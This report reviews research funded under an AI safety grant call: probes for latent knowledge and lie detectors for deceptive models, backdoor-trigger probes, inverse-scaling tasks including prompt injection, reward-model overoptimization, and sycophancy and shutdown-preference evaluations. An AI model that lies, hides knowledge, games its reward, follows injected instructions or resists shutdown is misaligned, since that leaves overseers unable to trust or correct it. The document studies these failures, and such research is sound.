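Peter Clark's group at the Allen Institute for AI tried to make models show the reasoning behind their answers. Its 2022 system, Entailer, generates statements that together would prove a proposed answer. To support the claim that a nail conducts electricity, it might write that nails contain iron and that iron conducts electricity. It then rates whether each statement is true and whether the conclusion follows, and looks for further support where its confidence is low. People judged that more than 70% of its chains of reasoning clearly showed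 how the answer followed, and the system was about as accurate as one that answered directly. A 2023 successor, REFLEX, compared a model's answers to related questions and changed those that conflicted. This made the answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without reducing accuracy.

Clark's group was already building such chains before the call, so the grant probably extended an existing programme. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are now more capable than these systems and handle a wider range of problems. They don't usually check each step as explicitly as Entailer did, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached the answer. Entailer has a related weakness, since it relies on the model's own answers to determine what the model believes, and a dishonest model could give false ones.

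## Can a model's beliefs be read from its internal activity?

A model's beliefs can be read from its internal activity only in a limited sense. Researchers can often train a probe on a model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. But nobody has shown that such a probe detects what the model itself believes, and probes do much worse on models that have learned to lie through training. Three papers on this subject from recipients' groups credit Open Philanthropy's support. The best-known one, on contrast-consistent search, credits only a fellowship for one of its authors.

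In the brief, Evans asked how far anyone can assess honesty without interpretability. A test of honesty needs evidence of a model's beliefs other than its statements. Evans also suggested that certain neurons might record which kind of writing a model is imitating, such as Wikipedia, and that switching them might make the model more truthful.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe usually learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. People can't supply labels for questions they can't answer, and those questions matter most when a system has information its supervisors lack. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The group, based mostly at Berkeley, included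 Dan Klein, one of the recipients, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had written the brief on measuring risks.

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and save a hidden state from each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
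4. Train a probe that turns each state into a probability that the text is true.

If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that assigned 50% to everything would satisfy this term, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

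| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 85% for "Yes" in the first row. The last row has the same loss but the opposite answer, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

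CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, corrected for a tendency to favour one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate (82.1% before and 83.8% after). Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may only have confused the model, rather than led it to give answers it knew were false. They didn't test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

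The only Open Philanthropy support listed in the paper's acknowledgements is Collin Burns's AI fellowship, which came from a separate programme. The paper therefore came from a funded group, but it is better credited to the fellowship than to Klein's grant.

### Features that pass for knowledge

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that CCS doesn't select for knowledge. They first proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe only has to give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question in one group and the reverse in the other, so the loss can't favour a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks letter counts.

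The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

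In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. A subtler version showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but didn't state her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and the rest gave the right ones, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

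A probe trained with labels did well in all of the experiments, so the hidden states contained the right answer, but nothing in CCS favored it over other prominent features. The consistency rule also seems to have contributed little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues had themselves reached 70.1% without it, by finding the direction in which the paired states differed most.

Burns had suggested a possible answer to this kind of criticism in December 2022. If only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could find them all and then work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that there are probably many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Their argument seems stronger,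 although neither side had counted the features.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly fixes this. It groups similar pairs and normalizes each group separately, which removes distractions like the word "Banana" before the probe is trained. The probe can still pick up Alice's opinions instead of the model's knowledge, because her opinions are just as consistent.

### When answers and probes disagree

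If a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, it is natural to say that the model lied. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT tested how often this description fits. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the answers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with those of probes trained on labelled examples. For GPT-J, the results were:

| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
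|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, general yes-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements between the probe and the model's answers didn't look like lying. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, which Liu and colleagues call confabulation. In other cases the probe and the model did well on different questions, so combining them helped. CREAK was the only dataset where the probe was often confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, and the probe also made many mistakes there.

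The comparison was also slightly unfair to the model, because the probe had learned from many examples and the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead on BoolQ. The acknowledgements list only one source of funding, a grant from Open Philanthropy. Hadfield-Menell received a grant under truthful and honest AI, and the subject closely fits Evans's brief, so the paper is one of the clearer results of the call.

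*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), from Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion, found a larger gap between what models encode and what they answer. Orgad and colleagues tested versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. They probed the words that make an answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier researchers had usually probed the answer's last token. They measured how often a probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Mistral's trivia answers, the result rose from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85 at the exact answer.

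They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to select one of the answers. When the model usually answered wrongly or gave no single answer consistently, this raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. So the model could produce the right answer, and its hidden states helped to identify it, even when it usually gave a different one. Some of the gain may have come from training the probe on labelled answers, the same advantage Liu and colleagues had noticed.

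When tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, the probes also rarely did better than a method that used only the probabilities the model gave its own words. The exceptions were datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several notions of truth rather than one. They credit several sources of funding, including "an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy", which probably came from the 2021 call.

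### Reliable authors and reliable sources

He He's group at New York University proposed that a model trained only to predict text distinguishes truth from falsehood by learning to recognize kinds of author. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that reliable sources write in similar ways and agree on many facts, so a model can group them into a "truthful persona". When a prompt resembles that persona's writing, the model continues with what such an author would say. The idea is close to Evans's guess about neurons that record an imitation of Wikipedia.

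"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" found that a probe could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the Alpaca model would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully before it began to answer. Fine-tuning the model on true answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on the others from 39% to 74%, although the facts were unrelated. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the model hadn't just got better at answering questions.

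This result could still reflect the patterns that make TruthfulQA easy to game. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

An experiment with invented arithmetic is better evidence for the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations from several made-up authors. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so 3 and 2 might make 5 for one author and 1 for another. When some authors were reliable across all operations, the model predicted true answers for another reliable author, even on an operation that author had not used in training. When each author was reliable on different operations, it did not do this consistently. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the same hidden state, whichever author was writing, so the model had apparently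 computed both and then selected one.

If language models work this way too, a probe for truth may instead detect what a reliable sort of author would write, which is useful information but isn't obviously a belief. The acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy, Amazon and Samsung as supporters of the work, and Open Philanthropy separately supported Javier Rando, one of the lead authors.

David Krueger's group at Cambridge studied a related question, whether models learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced famous people's names with random strings and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two meaningless tags, along with questions and answers about the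 same strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. The second stage used only new definitions, all of them correct.

The model then answered questions about the new strings better when the definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the first stage had changed how the model learned. The effect was small, but it also appeared in a network trained from scratch and in an image classifier. The effect depended on word order and disappeared when the person's name didn't come last. In one test, the model learned even more from a tag it had never seen, which the researchers couldn't explain.

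In the main experiment, a linear probe unexpectedly could not identify from the model's activity which tag had accompanied a string's definition, even though the tag had affected what the model learned. A model's training history can therefore affect its answers in ways that a probe does not detect. The acknowledgements list computing from Cambridge and the Center for AI Safety but not Open Philanthropy, so this paper is an output of a funded group.

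### Do concepts lie along straight directions?

Most of these probes are linear. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Victor Veitch, with Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe, showed in 2023 that people were using the phrase in three senses. A concept may be a difference that stays constant across pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", something a linear probe can read, or a vector for steering the model's output.

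To connect the three, they had to decide what it means for two directions to be perpendicular. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its final hidden state λ by a vector γ for each word, and the probabilities depend only on the products λᵀγ. Stretching all the γ vectors in one direction and shrinking the λ vectors to match would leave every prediction the same but change the angles. Ordinary angles are therefore partly arbitrary. Park, Choe and Veitch instead chose a measure, the causal inner product, that makes two concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently:

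⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0

For example, W could be male or female and Z English or French, since translating a text need not change the sex of the people in it. With this measure, the direction that separates word pairs also gives the direction for steering the model.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which Veitch co-wrote, gives a reason to expect such directions. It proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of language, learning to predict the next word produces them regardless of the network's design.

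Truth is a difficult case for this theory. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the original method needs pairs of single words, and no such pairs correspond to truthfulness. Others have used labelled statements to look for a truth direction. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found one in 2023 that worked across varied topics. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that this direction doesn't extend to very different tasks.

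Researchers were still building on Veitch's work in 2026, when *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argued that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses. Good Ventures lists Veitch's grant under human feedback, so this theory was probably not the project Open Philanthropy chose to fund.

### From probes to lie detectors

By 2025, researchers had moved from asking whether a statement was true to asking whether a model was lying. The usual definition of a lie is a false statement that the model believes to be false. Evans co-wrote a 2023 study of a lie detector that needs no access to hidden states. It works by putting unrelated yes-no questions to the model after a suspected lie and checking the answers for a pattern that indicates lying.

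Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained linear probes and reported that they caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2%. Others have tried similar probes on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with poor results.

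Monte MacDiarmid, who was on the earliest list of recipients, helped develop another detector at Anthropic. In 2024 MacDiarmid and others reported that a simple probe could almost perfectly predict when a model with an implanted trigger was about to misbehave. Training the trigger into the model may have made the misbehavior unusually easy to detect.

Liars' Bench (2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie. In one part, described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a model judges whether a statement is true after being told either to be truthful or to deceive. Its reply counts as a lie if it was told to deceive and misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. Detectors that work on one kind of lie often fail on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that this is especially common when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie.

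Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the broadest comparison. They first told 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models knew. All four detectors they tried worked better on more capable models, which is encouraging. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One model believed that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

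Here the detectors that used hidden states or word probabilities did much worse. Their median accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where guessing would score 50%. The best of them, at 65%, probes the model's activity as it answers the question "Did you lie?" A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 82%, but this overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had selected models that mentioned their secrets in that reasoning.

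Other honesty tests use only a model's answers. In MASK, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, a model answers a question asked neutrally and then answers it again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, the test counts the model as dishonest. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Companies can use MASK without sharing their models' weights, and xAI reported results on it for Grok 4. But the test would miss a model that also lies when asked neutrally.

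### What would count as evidence of belief?

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information related to truth and that a simple calculation can extract it, but not that the model uses the information. Researchers can test for use by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change. Even if they do, the test wouldn't show whether the direction represents the model's own view or that of someone it is imitating.

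This problem arises in practice when models role-play. A model told to play someone who believes the Earth is flat may be lying, or it may have taken on the belief while in the role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing such characters. It treats the results mainly as a comparison of the probes' training data, because a probe can learn incidental differences between its true and false examples.

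How much this matters depends on what the detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will help auditors notice something worth investigating, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal" with 95% confidence. A detector can be useful for the weak hope even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach.

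Better probes alone may not change that. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it or may only be repeating it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Labelling an example as a lie requires some other way to tell what the model believes, which limits researchers to testing detectors on lies they already know how to detect.

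## Who measured the risks that the call wanted measured?

Companies, nonprofits and contest entrants did most of the measuring. Only two recipients, David McAllester and Michael Wellman, were funded to measure risks, and the one paper known to credit such a grant is about software agents that negotiate. Yet within a year of the call's deadline, other researchers had measured much of what Steinhardt asked about.

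Steinhardt was most interested in failures that get worse as models get better, and preferred measurements that showed how a failure changes with model size.

### What the two grants produced

McAllester is a machine-learning theorist. No paper by McAllester is known to credit the grant, although one may exist.

Wellman's group at the University of Michigan studies strategic behaviour by simulating games. Wellman and Zun Li thank the US Army Research Office and Open Philanthropy in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They don't identify the grant, but it was probably the one from the 2021 call.

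Li and Wellman compared 17 ways of producing an agent that bargains over how to divide some items. If the players don't reach a deal, both get nothing. Training involves chance, so the same method can produce a good negotiator one time and a poor one the next. To account for this, they took ten versions from each method, simulated every pairing 20,000 times, and analysed a million random selections of one version per method. For each selection they found an equilibrium, a mix of methods from which neither player could gain by switching. A method's regret is how much a player loses by using it instead of the equilibrium mix when the opponent plays that mix.

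Average payoffs can be misleading because they include easy wins over weak opponents. In one version of the game, one method had a higher average payoff than another (6.09 against 5.98) but about ten times the regret (0.48 against 0.045). Regret is a careful measure of which training methods produce strong negotiators. But it doesn't measure whether systems pursue goals their designers didn't intend, which is what Steinhardt wanted to know, and none of the 17 methods involves a language model.

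A study of market manipulation comes closer to measuring such a risk. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a price calculated from trades in some market, so a trader holding them may profit by making bad trades that move the benchmark. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) tested simple manipulators and others trained by reinforcement learning. The manipulators earned less in the market but gained through the benchmark, probably at the expense of whoever held the other side of the contracts. This resembles Cotra's example of a business model that finds stealing profitable.

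Wellman is a co-author of the published version, but it isn't clear that the grant supported it. By 2020, the group had also been studying spoofing, a related way to mislead other traders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses both lines of work in a case study, so they have influenced thinking about AI risk.

The group's other work in these years was further from the brief. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (Smith and Wellman, 2023) presents a way for agents to learn games with less practice, and states that the work had "no direct broader impacts". *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mascioli, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast market simulator in which a trained trader earned 8–12% more than a simple one. The acknowledgements of *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025)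 list the Effective Altruism Foundation and the NSF. Open Philanthropy seems to have helped fund an existing programme on games and markets.

### When larger models do worse

In June 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and others launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest closely matched Steinhardt's request. Samuel Bowman, whose grant was for human feedback, was one of the organizers.

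The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $250,000 in prizes. After FTX collapsed that November, Open Philanthropy supported the contest with a grant of about $50,000 to the nonprofit FAR.AI. Entrants submitted sets of questions and evidence that performance fell as models grew, and the organizers also ran the questions on unreleased models from AI companies. They received more than 80 entries in two rounds. The rules allowed for a grand prize of $100,000 and second prizes of $20,000, but the organizers awarded only third prizes, of $5,000 each, to 11 tasks. Three of them show how different the causes can be:

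- Memo Trap asks for a famous saying with a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models have memorized more sayings and more often write the usual ending.
- Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was a good decision. Someone might take a 30% chance of winning $5 and a 70% chance of losing $100, and happen to win. The bet was bad, since it loses $68.50 on average. But in the examples in the prompt, good bets always win and bad ones always lose, and larger models were more likely to judge the new bet by its result.
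- Prompt Injection tells a model to repeat some sentences and ignore any instructions in them. Larger models more often followed the instructions.

Many of the trends didn't hold in larger models. Jason Wei and others at Google tested the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered every Hindsight Neglect question correctly.

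Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models are capable enough to do an easier but wrong task, such as judging a bet by its result, while only larger models learn the right one. The original trends were real but were poor forecasts, and the trend on TruthfulQA also reversed. This is a problem for Steinhardt's plan to predict risks from trends. A failure that is shrinking could also start to grow again. In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic found tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, so the contest's basic question is still relevant even though its results did not last.

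### How far to trust a reward model

Steinhardt had asked whether small errors in a reward lead to large losses, and whether more capable systems make this worse. Steinhardt's group at Berkeley gave a partial answer in January 2022, before Open Philanthropy had made any awards. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards. In a traffic simulation, the researchers rewarded cars' average speed instead of short journeys. More capable agents learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast. In some tests, performance on the intended goal got sharply worse once agents passed a certain level of ability.

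In October 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, which paid for the work, studied the same problem in language models. Having people score enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, called proxies, on its judgements. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the answers with the large reward model.

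The proxy's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the large model's score R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes how quickly optimization helps at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. With best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the peak comes at d = 2, or about the best of 150 answers. Choosing the best of 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one.

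Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so developers could roughly predict how far to trust a larger one. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model didn't raise the large model's score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

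Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't exploit the proxy more. This differs from the Berkeley result, perhaps because the researchers there chose rewards with obvious loopholes. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes of language model, and their large reward model can't be used to detect mistakes it shares with its proxies.

Researchers with grants under other headings built on this work. In 2023 David Krueger's group at Cambridge found that combining several reward models and giving more weight to the lower scores nearly eliminated the problem for best-of-n sampling. In 2024 Chelsea Finn and others at Stanford showed that DPO has a similar problem. It isn't clear that the grants paid for either study.

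### Asking models about themselves

Measuring many kinds of behaviour is expensive if people have to write all the questions. In December 2022, Perez and others at Anthropic published a way to have language models write the questions. One model generated statements that someone with a given trait, such as a wish to acquire power, would accept or reject, and another removed statements that didn't fit. The researchers produced 154 datasets this way. Human raters who checked samples agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

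Larger models were more likely to give the answer a user seemed to want, a failure called sycophancy. When users described themselves before asking about philosophy or research on language, Anthropic's largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's apparent view more than 90% of the time. RLHF didn't remove this tendency, and it made models more likely to say they didn't want to be shut down.

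Anthropic funded the work, and its authors include Olah and two of the call's recipients, Bowman and Roger Grosse. It measured far more behaviours than a university group could easily have tested by hand. But most of the questions are about what a model would prefer or do, and the model may only be imitating the way people write about AI when it answers. The sycophancy results are stronger evidence than the shutdown results because a model that gives the user's preferred answer is exhibiting sycophancy, not just describing what it would do.

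Researchers studied misgeneralization less systematically. In 2022 Google DeepMind published several new examples, including some in language models, but these don't show how often the failure occurs or how it changes with model size.

### Sudden abilities and long tasks

Steinhardt's request for warning of new capabilities led into a dispute about whether they appear suddenly. In 2022 researchers at Google and Stanford listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that the choice of score often creates the jump. If an answer counts as right only when all ten of its parts are right, a rise in a model's accuracy on each part from 70% to 90% raises its score from 3% to 35%. Scoring the parts separately makes progress easier to predict, but a user may still need the whole answer to be right.

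METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, began in 2022 as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its leader, Beth Barnes, had given Steinhardt input on the brief. Open Philanthropy supported the center that year, and METR has since relied on donations. In 2023 METR tested whether agents built from language models could do things such as acquire money or copy themselves to new computers. In one test described by Open Philanthropy, an agent built from GPT-4 researched a volunteer target and wrote a reasonable phishing email, but its fake web page was unconvincing.

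In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measured a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Steinhardt wanted this kind of forecast, though it concerns what models can do rather than what they try to do.

### The 2023 call for benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a much larger call, led by Cotra, for tests of language-model agents on difficult, realistic work. It expected to give $300,000 to $3 million per project, including the cost of using commercial models. Cotra and colleagues wanted tasks that resembled real jobs, including some that would take an expert several hours. They also wanted scores to rise gradually, but admitted they didn't know how to guarantee this, since models had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50% on several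 tests.

The call covered only part of what Steinhardt had requested. It excluded projects that measured models' alignment or values, or whether models refuse harmful requests. Open Philanthropy was now asking whether agents could do serious damage if they tried.

Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants, at least 12 times what McAllester and Wellman together could have received under the 2021 call's normal limit. A smaller companion call, the *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, led to another $2 million for work such as expert forecasts.

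Universities received several of the benchmark grants. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* records $547,452 for Graham Neubig to test agents on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. In December 2024, Neubig's group released TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated small software business. The best agent completed 24% of them. Longterm Wiki also lists $863,143 for Arvind Narayanan at Princeton to test AI research skills and $517,693 for a data-science benchmark at Cambridge. Outside the universities, Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* records $1.7 million for a test of whether models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research.

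Tatsunori Hashimoto, who already had a grant under the 2021 call, received $880,000 for a large experiment on research ideas, according to Longterm Wiki. In 2024 his group reported that experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a follow-up, researchers spent months carrying out ideas of both kinds, and the model's lead disappeared. The follow-up illustrates why Open Philanthropy wanted realistic tasks, because the ideas had seemed better before anyone carried them out.

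The British and American governments' AI safety institutes also used two of the benchmarks, LAB-Bench (biology research) and Cybench (hacking challenges), to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. There is much clearer evidence of practical use for these benchmarks than for anything from the two measurement grants of 2021.

One critic objected that at least two grants went to professors who were also building more capable agents. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that its benchmarks would speed up dangerous progress and decided the benefits were greater.

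### The funder's own judgement

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, opened another call because it thought capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Companies had promised to take precautions when models reached certain levels of ability, but those promises depend on tests that can tell when a model has reached them.

The funder found problems even with benchmarks it had paid for. A newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of five LAB-Bench categories. Cybench tested skills that lead up to dangerous hacking, but not the ability to find the most valuable unknown flaws. Such tests can help rule out a danger if a model scores low, but a high score doesn't show that the model could cause a catastrophe. The new call therefore asked for tasks that would take leading experts days.

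Some of the funder's questions were nearly the same as Steinhardt's. It asked whether simple tests could predict complex abilities, and whether someone could train a model to hide what it can do. It concluded that evaluators could describe current models but struggled to predict what later ones would do. A separate call that year, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), covered technical safety research more broadly.

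### Why the academic response was thin

The call may have drawn too few good proposals, but without application figures there is no direct evidence for this explanation. Professors did propose measurements in response to the 2023 call, when a funder asked for benchmarks and offered more money, but by then ChatGPT had made language models a much more popular subject.

The bar for grants may also have been high. Steinhardt asked applicants to use rich data, include proper controls and explain how their results would bear on future systems. But he also asked whether projects focused on large deep learning systems, and the paper that credits Open Philanthropy used fairly small networks, so Wellman's grant is weak evidence against a strict bar.

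There is better evidence that access to large models mattered. OpenAI trained many reward models and language models for its study, Anthropic tested models it hadn't released, and Google needed an exceptionally large model to see the contest's trends reverse. The 2025 call also warned that outside evaluators had too little access and that tighter security would reduce it further. But access can't explain everything, because contest entrants found good tasks with public models and Steinhardt's group learned a lot from small simulated agents.

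The recipients also did more measuring than the list shows, since Greg Durrett's study of length in RLHF and Bowman's GPQA both came from groups listed under human feedback.

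## Why did company laboratories overtake so many of the projects?

Company laboratories overtook many of the projects mainly because they controlled the strongest models and could afford to experiment on them. The recipients were also at a disadvantage because they planned their work before ChatGPT came out and did most of it afterwards. But companies did not overtake every project. OpenAI was already ahead on human feedback before the call opened, and in other cases companies adopted academic results or worked on them with the recipients.

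### New models came faster than progress reports

On 27 January 2022, ten days after the final deadline for applications, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), customers had been testing InstructGPT models for more than a year. OpenAI had therefore put RLHF into a product, at least on trial, about nine months before Open Philanthropy asked researchers to improve human feedback.

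The later releases line up as follows with a grant that began in April 2022 and ran for two years.

| Date | Month of grant | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 7 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | 10 | Meta offers its Llama model to approved researchers |
| March 2023 | 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and withdraws Codex, a model for writing code |
| July 2023 | 15 | Meta releases Llama 2 |
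| January 2024 | 21 | OpenAI shuts down GPT-3 and InstructGPT |
| April 2024 | 24 | The grant ends |

Someone leaked the first Llama within weeks. Meta tried to have the copies taken down and then gave up, as Vaughan-Nichols (2023) recounts in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*. Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023).

ChatGPT, Llama and GPT-4 all appeared between a recipient's first progress report, due around October 2022, and the second, due around April 2023.

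A two-year grant isn't necessarily too long in such a field. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 researchers who had been lead authors on papers about large general-purpose models. Their median project took 123 days, so a group could finish several projects during one grant and switch models between them. Durrett's group was studying Llama 7B by 2023, and Open Philanthropy had told applicants it expected many details to be uncertain until the work was under way. But each applicant had proposed a single project in January 2022, and a project about a weakness of GPT-J could lose much of its value once newer models no longer had that weakness.

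### What an average grant could buy

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured how long it takes to train models on the graphics processors (GPUs) that universities typically have. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what companies spend. The A100 in the table is a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia.

| Item | Approximate cost |
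|---|---|
| Four A100s, enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days | $85,000 |
| Eight A100s, enough to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters in 77 days | under $200,000 |
| Average grant under the 2021 call | $692,000 |
| All grants under the call | $16.6 million |
| GPT-4's final training run | $40 million |
| Buying the hardware for that run | $800 million |

A recipient could have trained a model the size of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, but the call's entire budget would have paid for only about two-fifths of GPT-4's final training run. The $40 million figure for that run covers energy and hardware depreciation during the run, but not staff or earlier experiments. Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

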